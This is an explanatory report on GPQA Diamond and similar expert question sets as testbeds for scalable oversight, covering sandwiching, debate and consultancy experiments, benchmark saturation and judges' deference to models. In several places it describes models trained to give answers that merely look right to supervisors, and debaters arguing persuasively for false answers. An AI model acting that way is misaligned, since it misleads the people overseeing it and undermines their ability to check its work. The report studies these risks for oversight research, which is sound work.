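# Saturated expert question sets as testbeds for scalable oversight: GPQA and its replacements

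## Why GPQA was built and where scores stand now

GPQA, short for Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A, is a set of hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. David Rein, Samuel Bowman and six others paid specialists to write and check the questions, and presented the set at the Conference on Language Modeling in 2024. AI developers adopted it as a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which they report each new model's accuracy. Rein and his colleagues also intended it as a testbed, a set of tasks on which researchers can try a method of supervising AI systems and check the result against known answers.

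The GPQA paper says that the difficulty of its questions "should enable realistic scalable oversight experiments". *Safetywashing* (2024), a study of what AI safety benchmarks measure, quotes this line and lists GPQA among the datasets researchers commonly use for such experiments. Rein gave the same account in a later interview, available as The Transcript Desk's edited transcript, *The AI Progress Chart Everyone Is Misreading*. He said a major motivation for GPQA was the problem of how anyone could trust a model's output on a task that takes a person a very long time or requires expertise the person lacks.

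### The supervisor who cannot check the answer

Developers train language models partly by rewarding answers that a supervisor approves. This works as long as the supervisor can tell right answers from wrong ones. Otherwise, training teaches the model to give answers that look right to the supervisor, whether or not they are.

An invented question shows how easily this happens. A drug halves the top speed of an enzyme's reaction, and also halves the amount of substrate (the molecule the enzyme works on) needed to reach half of that new top speed. Does the drug bind (A) only the empty enzyme, (B) only the enzyme that already holds its substrate, (C) the enzyme in either state, equally well, or (D) the substrate itself? The answer is B. A model might answer C and explain that extra substrate never restores the old top speed, so the drug cannot be competing for the substrate's place and must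 bind the enzyme whether that place is full or empty. This sounds fine to someone with no biochemistry, but a drug that bound both states equally well would lower the top speed without changing the amount of substrate needed to reach half of it.

Scalable oversight refers to methods that let a weaker supervisor reliably judge the work of a more capable model. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) describes the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. These methods are hard to test because researchers can't tell whether one succeeded unless someone can check the model's work.

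Sandwiching is a way around this. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) credits the idea to a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra. In a sandwiching experiment, non-experts supervise a model that knows more than they do but less than the experts who check the result. For example, an economist might use the oversight method being tested to work through the enzyme question with a model that has a fair but imperfect grasp of biochemistry. The biochemists take no part until she has committed to an answer, which they then compare with their own to see whether the method led her to the truth. The economist stands in for future experts, who will face systems that know more than any of them.

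Debate is one method researchers have tried in this way. Two models argue for different answers, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, decides which is right. The debater defending C gives the argument above, and the debater defending B replies that C doesn't explain the second measurement. The judge still knows no enzyme chemistry, but she now has one narrow claim to check. The hope, as Recchia and colleagues put it, is that exposing a flaw in a false statement is often easier than directly verifying a true one, which would give the honest debater an advantage.

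Researchers measure what the second debater contributes by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer before the judge. Experimenters usually assign that answer at random, whether right or wrong, but in open consultancy the model chooses it. A consultant defending C has no reason to mention the measurement that counts against it, so the judge will hear about it only if she thinks to ask. If judges reach the right answer more often after debates than after consultancies, the opponent has helped.

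These experiments all need questions where the judge lacks knowledge that someone else has. Much of the early debate research created this gap by withholding information from the judge. It often used QuALITY, a set of questions about long stories, and let the debaters read the whole story and quote from it while the judge could not read it. This setup is convenient but artificial, since giving the judge the story would immediately close the gap. Recchia and colleagues doubt that success under such restrictions will readily carry over to harder problems, where the obstacle is a lack of specialised expertise. GPQA was designed to collect questions where the gap comes from a difference in what people know.

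### How the authors made the questions

GPQA's procedure for writing and checking questions is expensive and rather laborious, but it provides most of what makes the dataset useful for oversight. A specialist writes a question with four options. A second specialist in the same field tries to answer it and comments, and the writer may then revise it. A third specialist in the field answers the revised version. Finally, three skilled people from outside the field attempt the question with unrestricted access to the web.

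The two expert validators check that each question has one objectively correct answer. This is necessary for ranking models, but it matters more in an oversight experiment, where only the answer key can show whether a judge was right to accept or reject what a model told her. The multiple-choice format also helps, because each question has three wrong answers that an experimenter can assign to a debater or consultant to defend.

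The non-experts check that a question is beyond a capable outsider with time and a search engine, which is what "Google-proof" means. The enzyme question would fail this check. A physicist with a browser would soon find a page on types of enzyme inhibition, match the two measurements to the pattern and choose B. The judge in a debate could do the same, and the researchers would then learn nothing about debating from her correct verdict. When a motivated outsider cannot find the answer, the judge has to rely on the models, which is the situation the experiment is meant to reproduce.

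GPQA cost about $120,000 to produce, excluding Rein's own salary, according to his post for NYU. He estimates that each question took roughly two hours, with 30 minutes for writing, 15 minutes for each of the two expert validations and 20 minutes for each of the three non-expert attempts. At an average wage of almost $100 an hour, each question cost nearly $200. Half of the time went to the non-expert attempts, which tested whether people without the relevant expertise would fail.

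The non-experts failed even though they spent over 35 minutes on the average question, partly out of interest and partly because correct answers earned large bonuses. The bonuses matter because a wrong answer from somebody who gave up after five minutes would be poor evidence that the question is too hard for non-experts, and a judge in a later experiment might simply work harder. As Rein points out, experts could also spend much more time on each question, but that could raise the cost of such a set to high six or even seven figures. Recruiting experts is also difficult, since the people with the deepest knowledge mostly have good jobs and don't need extra income.

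The full collection, before any filtering, is called the extended set. Papers that refer to GPQA usually mean the main set, which has 448 questions. GPQA Diamond is a subset of 198 main-set questions that met stricter criteria for both experts and non-experts. Rein explains that either both expert validators answered correctly, or one did and the other made a clear, demonstrable mistake. According to *GPQA Diamond*, a results page from Vals AI, a company that tests models independently, at most one of the three non-experts answered correctly. Diamond is therefore the part of GPQA closest to what sandwiching requires, which is specialists who agree on the answer and outsiders who cannot find it.

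Writers often attach GPQA's accuracy figures to the wrong set. Expert validators agreed with the answer key on 65% of the questions, a figure that Rein explicitly says refers to the extended set. He and his colleagues read all the validators' responses and found that in a quarter of the disagreements with the question writer, the validator stated or described a mistake of their own. These cases make up about 9% of the total (a quarter of 35%), and counting them as agreement raises the extended-set figure to 74%. The other disagreements are a mixture of faulty questions and mistakes that the experts didn't notice. A later section covers how many faulty questions remain in Diamond.

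Even with more than half an hour and unrestricted web access, non-experts scored 34%, about nine points above the 25% expected from blind guessing among four options. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, the results page of another independent tester, attributes both the 65% and the 34% to Diamond. Neither attribution can be right, because the 65% contradicts Rein and the 34% breaks the selection rule. If at most one non-expert in three answered each Diamond question correctly, their accuracy on Diamond cannot be higher than 33.3%. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2026) gives the 34% alongside the 65% for GPQA as a whole, so the 34% most likely describes the extended set too.

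Models' Diamond scores are often compared with the experts' 65%, but the comparison is unfair because the 65% comes from the extended set. The authors chose the Diamond questions partly because experts had answered them correctly, so experts would score higher on Diamond than on the extended set. The original validators' answers can't fairly measure how much higher, because they were used to select the questions. A fair comparison would need new experts who had no part in the selection.

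### Scores at release and in autumn 2026

In their description of Diamond, Zollicoffer and colleagues report that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, scored 39% when GPQA came out. Allowing for the mismatch between sets, this was a good starting position because the model scored a little above the outsiders and far below the specialists, as sandwiching requires. It also got most questions wrong, so a supervisor had plenty of errors to catch.

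In Vals AI's table, updated on 1 September 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview leads on GPQA Diamond with 95.45%, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with 95.20% and xAI's Grok 4.6 with 94.70%. Twenty-six models in the table score above 90%. Vals has archived the benchmark because it considers performance saturated, and no longer runs it on new models.

In newer independent testing, Artificial Analysis ranks GPT-6 Astra, which is missing from Vals's table, first with 96.3% at one setting and 96.1% at another. OpenAI reported 96.0% in its launch announcement, according to the software vendor Vellum. Developers' scores for their own products generally deserve some suspicion, though less on this benchmark than on most. Epoch AI, a research institute, compared developers' claimed Diamond scores with its own runs for eight models released between 2023 and 2025 and found no significant difference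 for any of them. Epoch's scores had a standard error, a measure of statistical noise, of about two to three points, so the comparison could have missed slight inflation. For Astra, inflation is not a concern because the independent scores are slightly higher than OpenAI's.

A question set is saturated when the best scores are so close to the attainable maximum that it no longer separates strong models. That maximum may be below 100%. In episode 47 of the podcast AXRP (2026), Rein describes a "noise ceiling", the level above which errors in the benchmark itself keep a model from improving its score. When the episode was recorded in September 2025, he already considered GPQA "mostly saturated or pretty close to it". Current scores support his view. The top ten models on Vals's list are within 2.3 points of each other, a difference of four or five answers on 198 questions. The two testers'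 results for the same model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, differ by 0.9 points, which is more than the gap between first and third place on Vals's list.

Someone who only wants to rank models can switch to a harder question set. Oversight researchers have a more specific problem, which is that top models now give few wrong answers to study. A model that scores 39% on Diamond gets about 121 questions wrong. The top model in Vals's table gets nine wrong, and some of those nine may be due to errors in the answer key.

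## What an oversight experiment needs from its questions

A shortage of wrong answers ruins some oversight experiments and hardly affects others, depending on what the experiment requires of its questions. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, for example, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wanted questions that had verifiable answers, that lay people could form some opinion on, and whose answers the judges did not already know. The conditions below draw on these stated criteria and on other experimenters' choices. Five apply to sandwiching, debate and consultancy, and a sixth applies only to sandwiching.

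### The conditions

Researchers must be able to trust the answer key without trusting the model. If the model wrote the key for the enzyme question and wrongly believed the answer was C, a judge who fell for C would count as a success. Carro and colleagues avoided this by taking their true statements from reliable outside sources such as NASA, but no domain expert checked the result. They record as true, for example, that 3D printing has made it possible to fabricate human organs, which depends heavily on what counts as an organ. They use this statement to group judges by whether their initial belief was right, so a well-informed sceptic could end up in the wrong group.

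Some tasks allow a mechanical check instead. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used programming problems, where a solution must pass a set of tests, and the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, where it must match a hidden grid exactly. They chose these after finding that most available benchmarks were saturated or had noisy labels. The programming check is not fully independent, because a language model generated the tests.

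The judge must also be unable to find the answer alone. Carro and colleagues' model judges fail this condition. Before reading any debate, they chose the true statement of two 79.58% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. When the researchers gave the models a true or false background belief, average accuracy fell to about 52%. But a model that answers according to a false belief it was given probably still has the knowledge, so it is a poor stand-in for a judge who never had it. The human judges met the condition, choosing correctly 48% of the time before the debates.

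Experiments on QuALITY give debaters knowledge the judge lacks only by withholding the story from the judge. Debate's advantage weakens when judges can read the story, and Elasky and colleagues think this suggests that some of the gain came from retrieving evidence rather than from better checking.

The model must know more than the judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) states this condition formally for two models and a judge. It gives each a single capability score and assumes that a higher score means higher accuracy on the questions. The weaker version of the condition requires the judge to score below the better model, and the stronger version requires the judge to score below both models.

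Comparing how many questions the debater and the judge answer correctly may not be enough to predict whether debate will help. In one of Elasky and colleagues' pairings, the debating model solved 65% of the programming problems and the judge 52%, yet debate did no better than consultancy. The critic, a second debater that agrees or disagrees with the proposed solution, was only about as good as the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Debate helped in the three pairings where the critic was clearly better at this. Five pairings are too few to settle the question, and in the two where debate didn't help, the judge also checked the work less after the critic had spoken, which could also explain the result. Still, a model can be better than the judge at producing answers without being better at assessing them, which is where the judge needs help.

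The questions need convincing wrong answers. Option D of the enzyme question, that the drug binds the substrate, is weak because such a drug would raise the amount of substrate needed to reach half the top speed, and in the question that amount fell. A judge choosing between B and D will probably get it right under any oversight method. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, a 2024 study of several oversight protocols, turned multiple-choice questions into two-way choices by keeping the correct answer and drawing one of the others at random. For the enzyme question, this would pair B with D a third of the time. Carro and colleagues instead wrote each false statement to match the true one in detail and approximate length.

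Finally, an experiment needs enough questions to measure an effect. Carro and colleagues tested whether a debate about one claim also improved people's judgment of a related claim. Accuracy rose from 50.56% to 58.43%, which they describe as the benefit carrying over, but the p-value was 1.0, so the result doesn't statistically support that. An experimenter needs about 170 verdicts with an oversight method and 170 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting even a larger rise in judges' accuracy, from 50% to 65%, at the usual 5% significance level. Putting the same questions to both groups lowers the number somewhat.

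Sandwiching also requires that the experts still know more than the model. Bowman and colleagues found that people who chatted with an unreliable model did substantially better than either the model alone or people without it. Such a result is informative only if someone can recognise a better answer than the model's. A biochemist who knows less than the model about enzyme kinetics can't tell whether an economist went wrong by believing it. On Diamond, experts probably no longer know more than today's leading models, although there is no fair expert score for comparison.

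### Own answers and assigned answers

In an own-answer experiment, the model answers the question and the judge decides whether that answer is right. In an assigned-answer experiment, the researchers tell each model which answer to defend, and the judge decides which answer is right. Both designs can use the same questions, with either debate or consultancy, but they measure different things.

In an own-answer experiment, the model might pick C on the enzyme question because it noticed the lower top speed but neglected the second measurement. In open consultancy, the economist hears only the model's case for C and must decide whether to accept it. In Elasky and colleagues' form of debate, a critic examines the answer and can agree or disagree. A good critic would disagree here and point to the second measurement. If the model had picked B, the right verdict would be to accept it, and the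 critic could do harm by inventing an objection.

This design measures whether a method helps the judge separate a particular model's correct answers from its actual mistakes, which are the ones that matter when developers use the judge's verdicts for training. Elasky and colleagues found that, in the three pairings where debate helped, it cut the rate at which judges endorsed wrong answers by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points and barely changed the rate at which they rejected correct ones. The researchers consider wrongful endorsement the more serious error because it teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas wrongful rejection only withholds a reward.

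The design's weakness is that it needs a model that makes mistakes. If the model picks B, and is nearly always right on the other questions, the economist can accept every answer without listening and score almost as well as an expert. Only the wrong answers test whether she can catch a mistake, so the number of questions then overstates the size of the test. If she catches half of the wrong answers unaided and 65% with the method, the experimenter again needs about 170 cases for each condition, but now all of them must be wrong answers. GPT-4, as it was when GPQA came out, would produce that many in about 280 Diamond-like questions, while the top model in Vals AI's table would need about 3,700.

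In an assigned-answer experiment, the researchers tell one debater to defend B and the other to defend C. The debaters may be two copies of the same model, as in Carro and colleagues' study, and both might answer B if asked directly. The economist reads their arguments and chooses. In the consultancy version, the researchers toss a coin to decide which answer the single consultant defends. However good the model is, there is always a wrong answer to assign. Diamond's 198 questions would be enough to detect the 15-point effect above.

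This measures whether the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood before a given judge. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue that existing debate experiments do not generalise to other protocols. They propose a general version of this measure, which scores every protocol by how far it favours truth-telling over deception. To compute this score, researchers need a model that can deceive when told to, but they don't need one that makes mistakes.

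The drawback of assigning answers is that the errors are artificial. A debater told to defend C may be able to identify the weak points in its case and steer the economist away from the second measurement, which makes it more dangerous than a model that has made a genuine mistake. It may also be less dangerous, because developers train models to be truthful and this may weaken its arguments for C. Carro and colleagues worried that debaters would drift towards the same position in different words, so they required each one to keep to a consistent line of argument. Results from assigned-answer experiments don't show whether the assignment made debaters more or less dangerous overall.

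Assigned answers also make consultancy look worse. A judge who always believes a consultant with a randomly assigned answer will be right half the time, even if the model can answer every question correctly. If she always believes an open consultant, she will be right as often as the model is. Elasky and colleagues prefer open consultancy as the comparison because it lacks a critic but does not force the model to defend an answer it would reject. A debate that beats assigned consultancy might still be less accurate than accepting the model's own answer.

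Some designs fall in between. In open debate, as Elasky and colleagues describe it, one debater chooses its answer and the other must oppose it. If the first debater chose B on the enzyme question, the researchers would still get a wrong answer from its opponent, but the mistake would again be assigned.

### Four meanings of "saturated"

Someone who calls GPQA Diamond saturated may mean that scores are near the maximum its answer key allows, that it can no longer rank the leading models, that models now score higher than the experts, or that the questions were in the models' training data. These often occur together, so they are easy to confuse.

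Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied saturation across 60 text benchmarks. Their definition combines two of these meanings. A benchmark is saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the benchmark's ceiling. If the scores are indistinguishable but not close to the ceiling, they call the benchmark stagnated. They leave human performance out of the definition because models that have passed human level may still differ measurably.

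To measure saturation, they divide the gap between the first and fifth scores by its standard error, the size of gap that chance alone would typically produce. If the result is R, the saturation index is exp(−R²). The index is close to 1 when the top five scores are close together and falls towards 0 as they spread out. The paper calls a value of 0.7 or more high, and 0.9 or more very high.

The study drew most of its 60 benchmarks from model developers' reports published between January 2022 and November 2025. Twenty-nine had high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high. Older benchmarks were somewhat more likely to be saturated (54.5% of those over 60 months old, against 42.9% of those under 24 months), though the trend with age was not statistically significant on its own. Larger test sets were less saturated. Keeping the questions private made no measurable difference, but this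 is weak evidence because the sample had only four private benchmarks. Benchmarks with free-form answers were no less saturated than multiple-choice ones. Expert-written sets were less saturated than others of comparable age, which is mildly encouraging for anyone planning a successor to GPQA.

The count of 29 needs some care because the index treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so it detects bunched scores at any level. LiveBench, a benchmark with regularly updated questions, has an index of 0.99 even though its top scores are only around 79%, and the paper describes this as stagnation.

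The index also depends heavily on how it weights the number of questions. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of that number so that very large benchmarks don't dominate, and Diamond's 198 questions therefore count as about 14. The Diamond scores in their study range from 87.7% for xAI's Grok 4 down to 82.9% for GLM 4.6, which gives an index of about 0.88. That is high, and it is still high, at 0.80, with the 564 questions the study lists for Diamond. Counting all 198 questions in full would give 0.16, which is low. When Akhtar and colleagues made the same change for every benchmark, the ranking barely changed, but only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band. The study is therefore better evidence of which benchmarks are more saturated than of how many are saturated.

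Those Diamond scores also show that a question set can be saturated in one sense but not another. Even with all 198 questions counted, chance could explain the 4.8-point gap between first and fifth, so the scores were already an unreliable way to rank the leaders. But the best model still missed about 24 questions, which gave an own-answer experiment more wrong answers to work with than today's top model would.

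Exposure to the questions in training is a separate problem from saturation. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, distinguishes the two and treats saturation as relative to a particular group of models at a particular date, not as a score that a benchmark passes permanently. LiveBench supports this distinction because its top scores bunched together even though its updates are meant to keep questions out of training data. For oversight, exposure matters most when the judge is also a model. A judge that was trained on the enzyme question may have memorized the answer, B, and ignore the debate. A human judge won't have memorized it, but she may face a debater that has and that cannot explain why B is right.

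### Which conditions each kind of saturation breaks

An oversight experiment depends on the gap between a model and its judge, so a question set can still be useful when it no longer separates the strongest models. The leading models score too close together on GPQA Diamond for it to be of much use in choosing among them, but the best of them is more than 60 points above the highest score the non-expert testers could have reached.

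The gap closes if a strong model replaces the human judge, since it could answer most Diamond questions without hearing a debate. Experimenters who want a model as judge have to choose a much weaker one and first test how well it answers the questions on its own.

The table is this report's own analysis, because no source compares the meanings of saturation with the conditions in this way. Its entries apply to a non-expert human judge except where they mention a model judge.

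| Meaning of "saturated" | Own-answer experiment | Assigned-answer experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Scores are near the maximum the key allows | The model gives too few convincing wrong answers, and so too few cases to measure an effect. Key errors may account for many of the apparent mistakes that remain. | Breaks no condition by itself, because the researchers supply the wrong answer. |
| The set cannot rank the leading models | Breaks no condition. With a leading model as judge, the supervised model no longer knows more than the judge. | Breaks no condition, with the same exception for a leading model as judge. |
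| Models are above the experts | In sandwiching, the experts no longer know more than the model. Other designs can continue if the key is sound. | Breaks no condition if the key is sound. |
| Models saw the questions in training | The model makes fewer mistakes of its own. A model judge may know the answer without help. | A model judge may know the answer without help. A debater may recall the answer but be unable to argue for it. |

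## Sandwiching after the model overtakes the experts

Ajeya Cotra used medical advice as one of her examples when she proposed sandwiching in 2021. GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading language model, had been trained on more medical research than any clinician could read, along with plenty of outdated and debunked material. It could probably give good health advice, but did not do so reliably. Cotra wanted to know how people with less medical knowledge than the model could get its best advice, and how they could tell that they had succeeded.

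In her proposal, the non-experts may question the model, train it or divide the work among themselves. If the specialists find the result falls short, the researchers revise the method and start again. The eventual goal, according to Bowman and colleagues, is a method that works on the first attempt, because nobody will be able to provide this correction once models know more than every specialist.

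### The first trial

Bowman and colleagues simplified Cotra's design by letting participants chat with the model but not retrain it, and by using an existing answer key instead of specialists. The model was an early chat assistant from Anthropic.

One task used MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to professional level. The other used QuALITY, whose questions are about stories that take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants had five minutes per question, while the model had the whole story. Five people worked on each task, answering 100 questions with the model's help and then another 100 without it.

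| Average accuracy | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People and model together | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People with the model's help scored about ten points higher than the model's best result alone. They still scored well below the experts, although the 90% expert score for MMLU was only a guess at how a committee of experts would do.

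The averages cover only four people per task. Bowman and colleagues excluded one participant from each group for scoring too high. On MMLU, the excluded participant scored 84% without help, against 57% for the others. On QuALITY, the figures were 89% and 49%. Both excluded participants had outscored the model, so they could not represent supervisors who know less than it does. Excluding them was reasonable, but as Bowman and colleagues acknowledge, it also removed the people the model was least likely to help.

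In a more serious departure from Cotra's design, participants saw the correct answer after each question. They barely improved between the first and second halves of the task, so the feedback probably taught them little. But it meant the experiment did not test whether non-experts can tell when their method has become reliable. The participants' confidence suggests they would have struggled to tell. When Bowman and colleagues pooled the assisted MMLU answers, the ones with the highest possible confidence, 99%, were right only 81% of the time.

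### How people and model together beat either alone

Participants thought cross-examining the model had helped them. They asked for individual facts before asking for an answer, and restarted the conversation to see whether the model would contradict itself. But in *Confirmation bias*, a separate paper from *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the conversations and found that participants sent more messages before giving wrong answers than before giving right ones. The averages were 5.6 and 4.5 messages on MMLU, and 5.8 and 3.6 in a second set of data from Bowman's team. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may simply have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest.

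The message counts cannot establish this. People probably ask more about harder questions, so longer conversations would end in wrong answers more often even if every extra message helped. A rough calculation makes the explanation more convincing. If people either know an answer or guess among the four options, they must know about 43% of the answers to score 57.2% alone. If they keep those answers and accept the model's on the rest, and the model is as accurate on the rest as on the whole set, they will score 75.6%, close to the participants' actual score of 75.4%.

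The close match is partly luck, because the assumptions are crude. Still, participants could have made the entire gain on MMLU without catching a single mistake by questioning the model. For QuALITY, the same calculation gives 72.0%, almost five points below the actual result. QuALITY participants could ask the model for a quotation and look it up in the story. Recchia and colleagues found no link between the length of a conversation and its success.

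Under these assumptions, the gain over the model is the share of answers that people know multiplied by the share the model gets wrong. On MMLU this comes to 18 points. On GPQA Diamond, non-experts who score at most 33.3% know at most 11% of the answers, and the top model in Vals AI's table gets 4.5% of the questions wrong. The gain would therefore be at most half a point, or one question out of 198.

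Research on other kinds of human-AI teams also suggests that Bowman's result was unusual. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, reviewed 106 experiments (370 effect sizes, according to MIT Sloan). On average, people working with AI did significantly worse than whichever of the two did better alone. Recchia and colleagues summarise the review as finding that teams usually beat both members when the people were better than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI when the AI was better. Sandwiching always pairs non-experts with an AI that is better than they are.

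The review's overall average is weak evidence about recent chat assistants, since the experiments from 2022 and 2023, taken alone, show no clear loss or gain. The results by task may be more relevant, because teams lost accuracy when they made decisions and gained when they created content, and judging a model's answer is a decision.

### Two experiments with less familiar questions

Recchia and colleagues then ran their own experiments on topics that few participants would know: contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. Every question had two answer options.

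In Study 1, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions, one per subject. They gave a first answer, chatted with a model for as long as they liked and then answered again. They knew the model was right most of the time but not always, and they could not use the internet. The researchers chose the questions so that the model, when asked directly, was right on exactly three of each person's four.

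The paper is inconsistent about which model this was. Its introduction to Study 1 names GPT-4, but the method section and an appendix make clear that the older, weaker GPT-3.5 set the 75% accuracy, wrote the arguments that some participants read, and chatted with them. GPT-4 supplied the answers in Study 2.

Participants' accuracy rose from 55% before the chat to 71% after it, but they would have scored 75% by asking the model once and accepting its answer. The four-point shortfall was statistically significant. The chance to earn a £6 bonus for useful questioning strategies made no detectable difference.

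Half of the participants also read an argument for each answer before chatting, much like a single-round debate. They finished at 73%, against 69% for the others, but the main test showed no significant benefit. The arguments did help on questions where the model was wrong, though this result comes from an exploratory analysis not planned in advance and needs to be replicated. If it holds, it is useful for oversight, because these are the questions on which a supervisor has to disagree with the model.

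Participants reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where GPT-3.5 had been wrong. In 40 of these, they caught its mistake by getting it to contradict itself, by working out the answer from different lines of questioning, or both. In another 20, GPT-3.5 switched to supporting the right answer during the chat, so the participant had no mistake to catch. In the remaining 12, some participants learned nothing useful, and four seem to have marked the opposite of what they meant.

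In Study 2, Recchia and colleagues gave people a better chance. They recruited 106 freelancers who had already done well on a short version of the task, and paid them to answer 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, participants read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching online without other AI systems. Specialists had checked the questions, and the researchers had reworded those on law and surgery so that a search would not turn up the originals. GPT-4 again answered 75% of the questions correctly.

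Half of the participants also received six research questions, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. This group scored 73% and the other 74%, not a significant difference. Neither group beat the 75% they could have scored without doing any research. The research questions may not have been very good, since specialists thought only about 40% of them would point a non-expert in a helpful direction.

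Researching a question also made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. Someone who expects the model to be right may find support for one of its minor claims and take it as support for the conclusion. The later participants, who earned $15 for every correct answer, showed the same pattern.

Another ten people researched the questions without seeing any AI answer, and they averaged 73%. The questions were therefore not Google-proof in GPQA's sense, which should have made GPT-4's mistakes easier to catch. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two others scored 50% and 58%. Scores varied much less among the people who had seen the answers, as one would expect if most of them usually followed GPT-4. The group of ten is too small to show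 that people do better without the model, and the researchers had not assigned people to it at random. Still, the participants who had both GPT-4's answer and 20 minutes for research did no better on average than GPT-4 alone or the people who only did research.

In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which human judges supervising a modern frontier model did better with an oversight method than with open consultancy. Elasky and colleagues have since reported that debate can beat open consultancy, but their judges were models.

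### What it takes to beat deference

The deference baseline is the accuracy a judge gets by always accepting the model's answer. It equals the model's own accuracy, a.

A judge who tries to do better will wrongly reject some of the model's right answers, at a rate r. She will also reach the right answer on some of the questions that the model got wrong, at a rate c. Her accuracy is then

a(1 − r) + (1 − a)c.

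This is higher than a only if the answers she gains, (1 − a)c, outnumber the ones she loses, ar. Rearranging gives the condition

c/r > a/(1 − a).

The right-hand side is the number of right answers the model gives for every wrong one. For a model that is right 75% of the time, this ratio is 3, so a judge who wrongly rejects 10% of the right answers has to correct more than 30% of the wrong ones to do better than deferring to the model. At 95% the ratio is 19, and the same judge could not beat deference even if she corrected every wrong answer.

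In Study 1, c was 37.5% (72 of 192). An overall accuracy of 71% then implies that participants wrongly rejected about 18% of the right answers. The ratio of c to this rate was about 2.1, and participants needed more than 3 to beat deference to the model. With the same rates, they would have beaten deference to a model that was right less than about 68% of the time, so the failure reflects the strength of the baseline as much as the participants' performance.

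On Diamond, a model that scores 95.45% gets 189 answers right and 9 wrong, so a judge improves on it only if the share of its mistakes she corrects is more than 21 times the share of its right answers she spoils. At the rates from Study 1, she would correct three mistakes and spoil 34 right answers, for a score of about 80%. She would probably reject fewer answers if she knew how good the model was, but she would then be likely to miss more of its mistakes too. Even if she corrected all nine, she could spoil no more than eight right answers and still beat the model's score.

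Diamond's four options make this harder. On a two-option question, a judge who sees that the model is wrong also knows the right answer. If she sees that the model's answer C to the enzyme question is wrong, she still has to choose among A, B and D. If she detects half of the model's mistakes and then guesses among the three remaining options, c is one in six.

Nine mistakes are also too few to measure c precisely. A judge who corrected six of them would have an estimated c of 67%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 30% to 93%. Some of the nine may be errors in the answer key, in which case she would lose credit for being right. Assigned-answer debate avoids the shortage of mistakes but cannot measure c.

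One might object that overall accuracy is the wrong thing to measure, since, as Elasky and colleagues argue, endorsing a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one. Suppose that each wrong answer a judge accepts does as much harm as w right answers she rejects, and let c be the rate at which she rejects wrong answers, whether or not she finds the right one. The condition becomes

c/r > a/(w(1 − a)).

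If w is 5, the ratio needed at 95% falls from 19 to 3.8. A method can therefore be worth using for training even when it lowers overall accuracy. But researchers should choose w before they see the results, since almost any method that catches some mistakes will look worthwhile if w is large enough.

### Whether experts still know more than the model

Sandwiching also needs experts who know more than the model. The best evidence on whether such experts exist for Diamond comes from OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, which announced its o1 model in 2024. OpenAI recruited experts with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions, and o1 was the first model to outscore them. Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*, which reproduces part of a news report, gives the scores as just under 70% for the experts and 78% for o1. The leading models have since gained about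 17 points.

OpenAI's experts, unlike the original validators, had no part in selecting the questions, but the selection can still affect their score. If all questions were equally hard and every expert had a 70% chance of answering each one correctly, two validators would both be right on 49% of the questions. They would score 100% on that subset, but a new expert would still score 70% on it, because the selection would reflect only the validators' luck. If experts instead all knew the answers to the same 60% of the questions and guessed on the rest, they would again score 70% overall. But nearly all the questions that both validators got right would be ones that experts know, so a new expert would score 97% on those.

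Selecting for expert agreement therefore tends to raise experts' scores, and how much depends on how widely the questions vary in difficulty. Diamond's other criterion, that non-experts mostly fail, probably lowers experts' scores by removing easy questions. OpenAI's experts scored only about five points higher than the 65% that the original validators scored on the extended set. The two effects may have largely cancelled out, or OpenAI's experts may have had less time or less suitable specialties. Better conditions would probably raise their score, but it would have to rise by more than 25 points for experts to outscore the leading models again.

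OpenAI warned against concluding from the result that o1 was generally more capable than a PhD. The result also doesn't measure how well experts can check an answer. If an expert answers each question alone and overrules the model whenever they disagree, she will score 70% however good the model is. She can do better only if judging an argument is easier than producing the answer. This is plausible, since some of GPQA's validators recognised their mistakes after seeing the question writer's explanation. A biochemist who overlooked the second measurement in the enzyme question might see its importance once somebody pointed it out.

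The answer key may also be more accurate than any one expert, because the question writer knew what the question was about and had comments from other specialists. A sandwiching experiment can then continue with the key in place of the experts. Bowman and colleagues did this for convenience in their trial, but with a leading model on Diamond there is little alternative. The drawback is that the key only shows whether the final choice is right. If an economist rejects answer C to the enzyme question for a bad reason and happens to pick B, this counts as successful oversight under the key, but a biochemist reading her reasoning would not count it.

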